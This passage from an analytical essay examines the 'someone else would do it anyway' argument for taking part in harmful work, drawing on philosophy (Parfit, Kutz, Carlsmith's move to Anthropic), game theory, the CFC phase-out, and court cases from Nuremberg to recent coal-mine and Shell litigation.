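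MacAskill answers three practical objections to his advice: altruists may burn out, fail to get a lucrative job, or adopt their colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggests trying such a career for a year or two, and guarding against temptation with a public promise or a legally binding deed to give.

MacAskill's argument has a larger gap, because the only moral objections he examines in detail concern harm to victims and the worker's integrity. Kutz's objection is neither of these, since he thinks Sophie could be taking part in a wrong even if she left nobody worse off and had no commitment against the work. MacAskill would probably point to Schindler, because he says that any harm-based objection must explain why Schindler acted well. But Kutz can accept that complicity is sometimes justified, and Schindler had a very good reason to take part in the Nazi war effort.

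### Joining a company you think is dangerous

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced a similar choice in 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic is a frontier AI company, one that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith puts the probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. He does not think that medical and economic benefits justify developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with current knowledge of how to make it safe. He thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways". He adds that people can also use this reasoning badly, for instance because they want to be involved.

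That might justify the company, and Carlsmith considers his own decision separately. He tentatively believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, but he might work there even if it didn't. As a rough rule, he expects a new employee to strengthen whatever an institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one needs a good reason to think her work will have the opposite effect. Even then, he says, joining might not be permissible. He does not try to settle that question in general, and relies largely on his intuition that some of the safety researchers he knows are right to work at AI companies.

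Carlsmith's case for joining depends on his being hard to replace. He thinks his background especially suits him to the work, and his taking the job would have done much less good if ten equally good philosophers had applied. The company's justification is that others would build the technology without it, while his is that others would not do his job as well. Both claims can be true because they are about different substitutes, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

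A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the essay "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". The commenter thought Carlsmith's replies were much weaker than the objections he had listed, and that he had ignored the option of opposing the company, for example by working for an international treaty. This criticism is partly unfair, because Carlsmith supports global restraint and argues that people inside AI companies can promote it by sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation. But he chooses not to explain how he compared the job with other work he could have done. That comparison matters because an employee who would do better than her replacement may still do more good somewhere else.

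Other readers asked about Carlsmith's shares in Anthropic, which could lose value if he advised the company to stop. He agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security, and said he might give them up later.

If Anthropic's project is wrong, Carlsmith would be complicit in it under Kutz's principle, though his complicity might be justified. Gunnemyr and Touborg would not blame him for the outcome if he cares enough about the people at risk, even if his work contributed to it.

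## Who is responsible when every firm reasons this way?

The tear-gas engineer could point to ten applicants who had never designed a canister, but competing firms often point to one another while all of them are selling. Suppose two firms sell the same pesticide, which washes off fields and kills the fish in a river. Either could supply every farmer in the valley at the same price. Each says, correctly, that if it stopped selling, the other would take its customers. If we count only counterfactual harm, neither firm has done any, but the fish would be alive if neither had sold the pesticide.

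### Acts that harm together

Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepts that neither gunman does any counterfactual harm, but thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He proposes that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The gunmen together kill the man, just as A and B together kill the fish.

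Almost any act belongs to some harmful set, so Parfit needs a rule for who is included. The man would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, yet Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit's rule is that the people who together do a harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. This excludes Astaire, and it can also exclude someone who does take part. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves another person's life in the only way possible, which kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Y would not have done this if X had not poisoned the man, so X alone could have prevented the death. X is therefore the whole group, and Y has not acted wrongly.

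For the pesticide, the smallest group is A and B, which is the right result. But suppose a minister could have banned the pesticide. She would then be the smallest group by herself, and the rule would no longer include either firm. A police force can also decide not to fire its tear gas, so under the rule none of the companies that supplied it would be responsible. The rule therefore works better for pollution, where there may be thousands of users and no effective regulator, than for weapons.

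Four years later, in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the claim that a person's act can be wrong because of what a group does. He owed much of this change to the philosopher Frank Jackson, who had pointed out in *Group Morality* that two people together can have an alternative that neither has alone. Parfit now held that, judged by all the facts, the gunmen together acted wrongly although neither of them did. These claims are consistent, just as people who are each weak can be strong together. He compared the outcomes to a map on which better results are higher ground. A and B are on the floor of a flat valley, where neither can get higher by moving alone, but they could climb out if they both moved.

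Each firm might find this comforting, since Parfit also says that only individuals can deserve blame. But he thinks blame depends on what people had reason to believe, not on how things turned out. If there is any chance that B will stop, A's stopping cannot make things worse for the fish and might save them. Parfit concludes that a consequentialist in this position ought to stop, though he adds that the problem changes if stopping alone would leave that person even slightly worse off. A would then have to weigh its lost sales against the chance of saving the river. Parfit also considers gunmen who agree beforehand to fire together. Each does wrong by agreeing, because he makes it more likely that the other will shoot. A firm that tells its rival "we will carry on if you do" may be doing something similar.

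Other philosophers derive the members' responsibility more directly from the group's. Jedenheim Edling describes a "Simple Principle": if a group has a reason not to do something, each member has a reason not to do her part. That reason cannot always be decisive, because if A's pesticide were the less poisonous one, farmers would switch to B's when A withdrew, and the fish would die sooner.

Budolfson argues in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that giving up consequentialism does not solve the problem. If buying factory-farmed meat once has no effect on how many animals farmers raise, the shopper harms no animal and, by the same reasoning, adds nothing to the farmers' profits. The shopper is not taking advantage of other people's restraint either, because there is no successful boycott. A rule against all involvement with wrongdoers would forbid buying almost anything, because oil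 companies routinely do serious wrong and almost everything in the shops was transported using their fuel.

Budolfson proposes that the strength of the reason against an act depends on how essential harm is to it. Harm is inessential to a tin of beans, which would be much the same if the oil industry behaved well, but essential to selling nerve gas for use in war. The pesticide falls in between, because the farmers want it to kill insects, not fish. Budolfson's defence of the ordinary shopper does little to help A and B, who are producers, because he blames the mistreatment of farm animals mainly on producers' decisions and on government policies that reward them.

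The book chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* suggests another possible answer, that responsibility depends on intentions. If so, it matters whether A would stop if B did, because a firm that would carry on regardless is only using its rival as an excuse.

### Two games

Most companies that use the argument say or imply that they would prefer nobody to make the product. If that is true, A and B both do better when both stop than when both go on, but they could still be in either of two quite different situations. The first table shows one of them, a prisoner's dilemma, with A's payoff listed before B's.

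| | B stops | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes on | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with the two countries racing to build AGI, each firm does better by going on, here by 1, whatever the other does. But when both go on, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both stopped, which makes this a collective action problem. Even if A learned that B was about to stop, A would still prefer to go on. A fine of more than 1 for going on would lead both firms to stop. With a fine of 2, a firm that goes on alone gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by stopping.

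The second table shows an assurance game, in which a firm gains nothing by going on if its rival stops.

| | B stops | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A goes on | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will stop. On average A gets 4*p* by stopping, and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, by going on. So stopping is at least as good if

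4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* ≥ ½

A will stop if it thinks the chance that B will also stop is above 50 per cent. That threshold depends on the payoffs. If A's payoff from stopping alone were −3 instead of 0, A would need to be 80 per cent sure that B would stop too.

In an assurance game, saying "they will do it anyway" can make it true. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will stop. Stopping is worth 2.4 and continuing 2.2, so both are inclined to stop. Then A's chief executive tells a newspaper that B will never give up the pesticide. B's managers take this to mean that A has decided to continue, and they lower their estimate to 40 per cent. Stopping is now worth 1.6 to B and continuing 1.8, so B continues, as A's chief executive predicted. In a prisoner's dilemma the interview would have changed nothing, because B would have continued anyway.

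Some firms are in neither game. Two arms manufacturers, for example, may each make more money when both sell than when neither does. Each can truthfully say that its rival would fill the order, but that is not why it stays in the business. The people the weapons injure do not appear in either table, so two firms could reach a stable agreement that benefits them without helping anyone else.

### What a firm that means it owes

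The argument that B would sell the pesticide anyway shows at most that A achieves nothing by stopping alone, not that A would achieve nothing by trying to get both firms to stop. In 1984 Parfit wrote that someone who has done the best he could by himself may still not have done what he ought. In his view, that person should also have asked whether he belonged to a group that could do better, and should have persuaded the group to do so if he could. The 1988 draft does not remove this duty, because one person can persuade others and thereby change the outcome.

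A's most obvious offer is to commit to stopping if B verifiably stops too. If B refuses, A loses very little, because it can carry on as before. If B accepts, each firm gets 3 instead of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Parfit points out that if both can trust each other to keep their promises, each has a motive to join such an agreement, knowing that it will not take effect otherwise.

In the prisoner's dilemma, firms A and B would both be tempted to break a promise to stop. A firm that blames competition for its conduct therefore has a strong reason to support binding rules with penalties, which would remove the temptation for everyone. It often also needs the government's involvement because competition law tends to treat a private agreement between rivals to cut output as a cartel. If A says it cannot stop without knowing what B will do, it should also let outsiders check its own conduct,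 since B can fairly say the same about A.

So A must not lobby against the limits it says it needs. It could reasonably oppose a rule that was badly drafted, or one that bound A but exempted B, but it would then have to say which rule it would accept. A company that says publicly that it cannot stop alone, but urges legislators not to make the whole industry stop, is protecting the conditions it complains about.

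A firm can easily claim to accept these duties without meaning it. It can promise to stop when every competitor has stopped, knowing that this will never happen, or demand verification that no inspector could provide. It can endorse regulation in general and fight each bill that comes up. A specific promise is harder to fake, because it states which rivals it covers, how much each would have to cut, what evidence would be enough and who would judge it. Lobbying records can show whether a firm opposes the rules it claims to support. We can also ask it to pay now for things that would make a later agreement easier, such as research into a safer product. Meeting these tests doesn't prove that a firm is sincere, but it makes it harder for the firm to back out and for its rivals to use it as an excuse.

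### CFCs

Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) eventually escaped this circle. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drifted into the stratosphere and released chlorine, which destroyed the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The biggest producer, DuPont, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1975 DuPont pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

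American shoppers turned against CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. European governments rejected the American approach, and their producers continued to sell CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market as a result. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up a trade association to resist them.

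By 1987 American producers and their customers were urging the government not to act alone again. They said the 1978 ban had killed American jobs and done little to reduce world emissions, according to a trade magazine quoted in a London libel trial transcript, McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994). Some officials agreed. An internal government paper commenting on the EPA's plans claimed that action in the 1970s had not reduced emissions and that "Unilateral action in 1987 would be no more successful" (Reagan Library, 2024).

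DuPont's own account contradicts the claim about the 1970s. In a statement circulated in September 1986, DuPont said that the American restrictions, and generally milder ones in some other countries, had caused world production to fall and stay below its 1974 peak until 1983. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the later rise to refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam. European firms had not simply replaced the missing American sprays. A ban on using a product removes the customers as well as the supplier, so a foreign rival has nobody to sell to, whereas withholding oil leaves the buyers in place. The ban did hurt American producers, but their losses are not evidence that world production didn't fall.

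DuPont also changed its position in the 1986 statement. It said that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective" and supported an international limit on CFC emissions. It did not propose to give up CFCs, and it still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It said substitutes could be available in volume within about five years if companies had an incentive to make them, which neither the market nor regulators had provided. That was true, but DuPont had spent part of the intervening period resisting the regulations that would have provided that incentive, and had stopped funding its own research into substitutes. Until 1986, then, it had done far less than a company should if it sincerely believes that only joint action will work.

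Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, had a better argument against acting alone. He told a congressional subcommittee that American controls might reduce the pressure on other countries to reach an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. A government that has already made its cuts has less to offer in return for everyone else's. But this is a reason to offer cuts on the condition that others make them too, and it justifies waiting only if someone makes that offer.

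The United States and 23 other nations signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, according to EPA (1987). It required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the century. A White House paper from earlier that year, held in the Reagan Library, had listed the risk that members would be at a competitive disadvantage to non-members. The negotiators addressed this risk by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to ban CFC imports from them within a year of the treaty's taking effect, and later restrictions covered exports and some products containing CFCs. The treaty would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

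The prisoner's dilemma table shows why these terms helped. Suppose losing trade with members lowers a country's payoff by 2. If the others join and it stays out, it gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by joining. If nobody joins, there are no members to refuse its exports, so it still gets 1. The trade measures therefore turn the dilemma into an assurance game. The ratification rule removes most of the remaining risk, because a country that ratifies when too few others do is not yet bound to cut anything, and so still gets 1 instead of 0. Joining is now never worse than staying out, and it is better if the others join. This is a simplification, since real countries differed in size and in what they stood to lose, but it fairly describes what the negotiators were trying to do.

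### From a treaty to a phase-out

On 22 February 1988 three senators challenged DuPont to honour its pledge from the 1970s. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. In mid-March a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely, though he gave no date. *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, an article by Glas, the head of the company's CFC division, later gave the turn of the century as the goal.

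DuPont had not had to act on its 1975 pledge for thirteen years, but the pledge gave the senators something to hold the company to. It also shows that a promise is weak when its maker decides whether the condition has been met. On 4 March DuPont judged that the condition had not been met, and it changed its mind within three weeks only because of an outside report.

DuPont said that it had simply followed the science, and one of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company already knew those effects. CFCs had become barely profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few competitors could make them. Greenpeace quotes Glas as seeing "a tremendous market potential" in the regulation of a $3 billion business, though it does not reproduce the original interview. DuPont's head of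 external affairs also told his colleagues that other producers would announce a withdrawal if DuPont did not. Once everyone expected CFCs to disappear, the fear that a competitor would act first became a reason to stop making them.

None of this makes DuPont's support for the treaty insincere. A conditional commitment does not require a company to lose money, and rules that make restraint profitable are more likely to last. But DuPont's later conduct suggests that it followed its interests fairly closely. It encouraged the government to phase out CFCs sooner while arguing against early limits on HCFCs, the less damaging substitutes it planned to sell.

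The problem was also unusually easy to solve. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated production, and they already reported their output through a trade association. They had identified substitutes by the early 1980s and could expect to sell them to many of the same customers. CFCs made up so little of a refrigerator's price that buyers would hardly notice if a substitute cost more. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 frightened the public before scientists had agreed on its cause. Developing countries, whose consumption was growing quickly, were harder to bring in, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the change.

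Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that climate negotiators can expect the same help from industry, because the costs of cutting emissions fall heavily on particular producers while the benefits are spread across the world. A coal company cannot usually switch to making solar panels as easily as DuPont could switch to another refrigerant. A company whose customers want a weapon because of the injuries it causes may have no harmless substitute to sell.

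## How have courts answered the argument?

Suppose a fisherman sues the two pesticide firms, A and B, over the dead fish. Each firm replies that the fish would have died without it. Civil courts take this reply seriously because they ordinarily ask whether the harm would have occurred *but for* the defendant's act. In an English case from the 1960s, a night watchman went to a London hospital after drinking tea that contained arsenic, and the doctor on duty sent him home without examining him. The watchman died. The court found the hospital negligent but refused his widow damages, because the treatment he needed would have come too late.

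This is a sensible result for the hospital, which did not put the arsenic in the tea. But if the court hearing the fisherman's case applies the same test to A and then to B, it will find that neither firm caused any harm.

### Two fires

American judges met this problem in a series of railway cases. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire, which joined another fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed the timber. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held the railway liable for the whole loss, since otherwise two people who had each carelessly started a fire could both escape liability by pointing to the other's fire.

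The Wisconsin judges would not have held the railway liable if it had proved that the other fire started naturally. The current Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, drops this exception. When either of two fires would have done the damage alone, it treats both as causes, even if nobody was to blame for one of them.

The legal scholar Richard Wright gave the usual explanation in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. The railway's fire, the wind and the dry timber form such a set. The wind and the dry timber would not have been sufficient without the railway's fire, so the railway's fire was a cause. The other fire was also a cause, as part of a different set.

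The test also deals with the assassin who has a backup. The shooter's bullet belongs to a set of actual conditions sufficient for the woman's death, but the backup never fired, so no bullet of his belongs to such a set. A rival's hypothetical sales are not actual conditions either. If the shopkeeper's cigarettes make the child ill, the shopkeeper therefore cannot use the replacement argument that the shop across the road would have sold the child the same packet.

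A plaintiff who can prove causation may still lose. The seller may have had no legal duty to the victim, or the buyer's free decision to misuse the product may relieve the seller of liability. Courts can also reduce the damages if the victim would have been harmed anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a New Hampshire case from 1932, a boy lost his balance on a bridge and grabbed an electric wire, which killed him. The court said that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the electricity company had shortened his life very little, and a jury should award damages accordingly. But the boy's fall was an accident already under way, which is very different from a rival's readiness to commit the same wrong.

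### Defendants who said that others would have been worse

After the Second World War, some defendants made the better-us argument in court. Franz Schlegelberger ran the German justice ministry in 1941 and 1942, while it was using the courts to persecute Poles and Jews. He told an American tribunal at Nuremberg in 1947 that a worse man would have replaced him if he had resigned. The judges saw much truth in this, because his successor, Otto Thierack, was worse. They still convicted Schlegelberger and sentenced him to life in prison. He claimed to have been protecting the courts from Himmler's police, but he had done this by making the courts do much of the police's work.

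In 1949, the Supreme Court for the British occupation zone was more sympathetic to psychiatrists who had taken part in the Nazi programme for killing disabled patients. The psychiatrists said they had put some patients on the lists to keep others off, and that loyal Nazis would have replaced them and sent more people to their deaths. The court held that their conduct was unlawful but that a doctor who had really acted to save as many patients as possible could escape punishment. In Austin's terms, this is much closer to an excuse than a justification. The psychiatrists had to show how their actions differed from what a replacement would have done, which Schlegelberger could not do convincingly.

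In 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher. The firm they ran had sold Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide, to the SS, who used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. The prosecution had to prove that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the defendants knew what it was for. It did not have to prove that the SS could have obtained the gas only from this firm, although another German firm distributed the same product. Tesch and Weinbacher denied knowing how the SS used the gas, but the court convicted them and they were hanged.

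These tribunals therefore did not accept replaceability as a defence to taking part in murder or persecution. That fits Kutz's view of complicity better than the view that people are responsible only for harm that would not have happened without them. Schlegelberger's case is especially strong evidence, because his judges largely accepted that someone else would have replaced him.

### Erdemović

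In the case of Dražen Erdemović, international judges had to decide whether it matters that the defendant would have been killed for refusing. Erdemović, a young Croat in the Bosnian Serb army, belonged to a unit that shot hundreds of Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica at a farm in July 1995. He thought he had killed about 70. He said that he had refused at first, and that his superiors had told him he could line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. If he had joined them, the other soldiers would almost certainly have killed him and then the rest of the victims.

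Dražen Erdemović pleaded guilty before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which sentenced him to ten years. In October 1997 its appeal judges ruled three to two that duress, a threat that overpowers a person's free choice, could not be a complete defence for a soldier who had killed innocent people and could only reduce his sentence.

Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, two of the majority, found that national laws conflicted, since English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder but many other European systems do, at least in principle. They therefore chose the rule they thought best suited to war, where the law has to protect defenceless people and can expect more courage from soldiers than from civilians. They declined to decide the matter by weighing some lives against others, so it did not help Erdemović that his refusal would have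 saved nobody.

Judge Antonio Cassese drew the opposite conclusion from the conflict between national laws. He thought that if states had not agreed on a special rule for killing, the general rule on duress should apply. That rule requires an immediate threat to life or limb, no other way to escape it, a crime that is not out of proportion to the threat, and a defendant who did not get into the situation voluntarily. Cassese accepted that someone who kills innocent people to save himself will hardly ever meet the proportionality requirement. But he thought it could be met if others would have killed the victims anyway, because refusing would then only add one more death.

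Cassese relied partly on a 1948 Italian case in which a court acquitted a man called Masetti, who had organised a firing squad under threat. The court reasoned that Masetti's death would not have saved the prisoners. Cassese argued that the law should demand only what society can reasonably expect of people, which does not include martyrdom. He wanted a trial court to find out whether the threat was as Erdemović described it, and did not say that Erdemović was innocent. Judge Ninian Stephen also dissented. He pointed out that English law refuses the defence because nobody may choose his own life over another person's, whereas Erdemović did not face that choice.

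Cassese's argument seems stronger as an account of what Erdemović deserved. But under it, the more men a commander forces into a firing squad, the more easily each can argue that refusing would have been pointless. The majority's rule avoids this by treating every soldier the same, although few frightened soldiers will be thinking about appeal rulings. The disagreement made little practical difference to Erdemović. The judges sent his case back because he had not properly understood his plea, and in 1998 he received five years for a war crime. The treaty that set up the permanent International Criminal Court, adopted the same year, followed Cassese in allowing duress as a defence even to killing, if the defendant did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he was trying to avoid.

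Even Cassese's opinion would not help a company that sells weapons. He gave weight to the certainty of the victims' deaths only because the defendant also faced death. A manufacturer that turns down an order loses money, so it is closer to a man who kills a doomed villager for jellybeans.

### Proving that other coal would take its place

Court cases about mines and oil wells usually concern a prediction that an official has to make about what will happen if the project goes ahead, not an accusation that the company did wrong. What other producers would do is plainly relevant to that prediction.

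Courts in Queensland at first accepted the companies' forecasts. In 2014 the state's Land Court found that if the proposed Alpha mine was never built, power stations would burn just as much coal from elsewhere. The Queensland Court of Appeal ruled in 2016 that the Land Court had been entitled to reach this conclusion on the evidence. The Land Court had meanwhile made a similar finding about Adani's Carmichael mine. In August 2016 the Federal Court upheld the federal approval of Carmichael, which conservationists had challenged. The environment minister had doubted that anyone could link this particular mine to harm to the Great Barrier Reef, partly because its coal might only displace other coal, and the judge found nothing unlawful in his reasoning.

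Judicial review tests whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. In the Carmichael case, the judge allowed the minister to rely on displacement without finding that it would happen, so the ruling is weaker support for the replacement argument than it appears.

American judges were less willing to defer in *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The bureau had approved four leases in Wyoming covering about two billion tons of coal. It said refusing them would make no difference to national emissions, because power stations would buy the same amount elsewhere. The Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals called this assumption irrational and found no support for it in the bureau's own records. Withholding so much cheap coal would raise the price, and some power stations would switch to other fuels. Economists use the same reasoning to estimate replacement rates. The judges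 told the bureau to redo its analysis but did not cancel the leases.

In *Gloucester Resources v. Minister for Planning* (2019), Brian Preston, the chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, rejected the argument on two grounds. Gloucester Resources wanted to mine coking coal at Rocky Hill, near a country town, and said that steelmakers would otherwise buy coal from mines abroad. Preston found this speculative because the company had not shown that those mines would go ahead or that their governments would approve them. He also said that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because some other, hypothetical project might have the same impact. He refused the mine, though its effects on the landscape and the town would have justified refusal even without its effect on the climate.

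On his second ground, Preston rejects the argument in principle, which is unusual in these cases. But he describes the alternative project as uncertain as well as hypothetical, so he leaves some doubt about whether he would do the same if its owners had already started digging. A planning judge can also take this position more easily than a consequentialist philosopher, because under planning law a judge often has to decide whether a particular project is acceptable, not whether the world would be better off without it.

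In 2022, the Queensland Land Court departed from its earlier findings. Its president, Fleur Kingham, was not persuaded that Waratah Coal's proposed mine would make no difference to global emissions, and she recommended that the government refuse it. The earlier findings did not bind her because they depended on the evidence about other mines.

In England, a company wanted to open a coking coal mine near Whitehaven in Cumbria. It claimed that British and European steelmakers would use its coal instead of American coal, so burning it would add little or nothing to emissions. The government accepted this and approved the mine in December 2022. In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court decided, in a case about an oil well in Surrey, that an environmental assessment must cover the emissions from burning the extracted fuel. The High Court quashed the Whitehaven consent that September because the government's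 assessment had left out the emissions from burning the coal. The judge, David Holgate, also found legal errors in how the government had dealt with the claim that the mine's coal would replace other coal. He did not rule out such a claim if it were properly supported.

### One mine in two courts

The case over the Mount Pleasant mine in New South Wales shows how much depends on the wording of the law. In 2023 Tanya Plibersek, the federal environment minister, defended the extension of Mount Pleasant and another mine partly with the replacement argument. The Newcastle Herald's *Federal Court dismisses mega mine challenge* puts the two mines' lifetime emissions at more than a billion tonnes, 876 million of them from Mount Pleasant. Justice Shaun McElwaine upheld her decision in October 2023. According to Bloomberg's *Australian Court Backs Coal Mine Expansions in Key Climate Case*, he said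 the case did not involve any denial of climate science but had raised questions about the assessment of global warming that parliament might want to consider. The mines' opponents lost again on appeal in 2024.

Meanwhile a group of local farmers and residents had challenged the mine's separate approval under state law. In 2022 the state's Independent Planning Commission had allowed MACH Energy to dig another 406 million tonnes of coal and continue until 2048. About 98 per cent of the project's emissions were scope 3, mostly from customers burning the coal abroad. The commission set conditions for the other 2 per cent and left the scope 3 emissions to national policies and international agreements such as the Paris Agreement.

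The residents lost in 2024 but won on appeal in July 2025, when the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the commission should have considered how climate change would affect the area around the mine. According to Climate Case Chart, the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected that reasoning on 7 October 2026 but found, by three to two, that the approval was invalid for another reason. State planning rules required the commission to consider setting conditions to minimise greenhouse gas emissions "to the greatest extent practicable". The majority held that this requirement covered scope 3 emissions and that the commission had not considered setting conditions to minimise them.

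The court did not decide whether other mines would replace the coal. The commission had relied on other governments to regulate the emissions, while the replacement argument is that other producers would cause them anyway. But both arguments treat the emissions as somebody else's responsibility, and the majority was unsympathetic to that. Justice Michelle Gordon said the emissions do the same damage however officials classify them, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s top court puts fossil fuel developers on notice*. Justice Robert Beech-Jones called the duty to consider conditions "much sharper" than a duty to check that somebody else is regulating the emissions, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Scope 3 In Scope* (2026) reports.

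That law firm warns against reading the judgment as a general ruling on climate change, because it depends on two provisions of New South Wales law. The duty is also only to consider conditions on scope 3 emissions. National Law Review's *No Shortcuts on Scope 3* (2026) contrasts Mount Pleasant with an earlier gas project at Narrabri, where the commission complied by considering such conditions, even though it decided against them. Lawyers for the residents were more hopeful. Drugmand's *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds* (2026) quotes one as saying that the effects would "reverberate around the world".

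The mining industry answered with the replacement argument. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Australia's top court rules against coal mine in landmark climate case*, Aaron Morey, head of Western Australia's Chamber of Minerals and Energy, said the decision would only drive investment to competing countries, many with lower environmental and safety standards. This is the better-us argument again. It may be true of some investment, but moving a project could also delay it or raise the price of its gas.

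The High Court sent the case back to the Land and Environment Court to decide whether new conditions could rescue the approval. The existing permission was due to expire in December 2026, and the state's parliament acted without waiting for that decision. Citing the jobs of nearly 400 workers, it passed a bill that lets the mine produce up to 16.5 million tonnes of coal a year until the end of 2032. The bill was awaiting formal assent when National Law Review's *Legislation Passed for Mount Pleasant Mine Following High Court Decision* (2026) described it. The mine's new conditions are to include a plan that allows exports only to countries aligned with the Paris Agreement. Buyers elsewhere could turn to another supplier, so the limit will probably have more effect on who burns the coal than on the total amount burned.

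### Shell

In the Netherlands, the substitution argument helped Shell win on appeal after failing in a lower court. In 2021, the environmental group Milieudefensie persuaded a court in The Hague to order Shell to cut its net emissions, including those from customers burning its products, by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. Shell had argued that competitors would take over its sales. The judges doubted that competitors would replace all of them, and said that Shell had its own responsibility in any case.

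The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a legal duty to limit its emissions, but found too little scientific agreement on the percentage by which a single company should cut them. It also thought that an order covering customers' emissions would achieve nothing. Shell sells a great deal of fuel that it buys from other producers. It could comply by giving up some of that trade, and another company would then sell the same fuel to the same drivers.

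The court was probably right on this narrow point. If a trader stops reselling petrol, the refinery can still make it and customers still want it, so the replacement rate should be close to 100 per cent. But a producer that leaves oil in the ground removes that oil from the market, and the same judges thought that Shell's plans for new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

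### Principle or evidence

Whether courts reject the argument in principle or for lack of evidence depends mostly on the legal question before them. Tribunals judging people for their own part in a crime have usually rejected it in principle. Schlegelberger's judges convicted him even though they believed his account of his successor, and the *Erdemović* majority gave no weight to the fact that the victims would have died anyway. Courts reviewing fossil fuel projects have mostly treated replacement as a forecast that may be sound or unsound, with Preston's second ground as the main exception. A court asked for an order has to consider whether the order would do any good, so the argument worked for Shell even though the judges thought the company had a duty to cut its emissions.

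When courts treat replacement as a question of evidence, the result can depend on which side has to prove it. Nobody can observe what other mines would have done, so the side with the burden of proof is likely to lose. Gloucester Resources had to persuade a judge who was making the planning decision afresh, and it failed because its forecast was speculative. Carmichael's opponents had to show that the minister had acted unlawfully, and they lost even though the forecast against them was also speculative.

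## Does the argument change how people behave?

Schlegelberger may have thought of the replacement argument only when he needed a defence. Economists test whether it influences people while they are deciding by offering volunteers real money to do something harmful and varying how much the harm depends on any one person's choice.

### Money for mice

In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in *Science* in which people in Bonn could earn money by letting a mouse die. Some chose alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die, after watching a video of mice dying in gas. Of these 124 people, 46 per cent took the money. Others bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72 per cent of the 36 sellers accepted €10 or less at least once. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 76 per cent of sellers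 did. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

The bargaining pairs do not test the replacement argument, because either person could save the mouse by refusing, and nobody could take their place. Critics also doubted that the market was responsible for the difference. A reply also titled *Morals and Markets*, in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, suggested that Falk and Szech had changed more than one thing at a time.

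Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) identified one such change in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* Falk and Szech had people who decided alone choose once, but gave traders ten rounds and counted the lowest price each trader accepted across those rounds. Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the bargaining and the number of rounds separately. In their experiment, 404 students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

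| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

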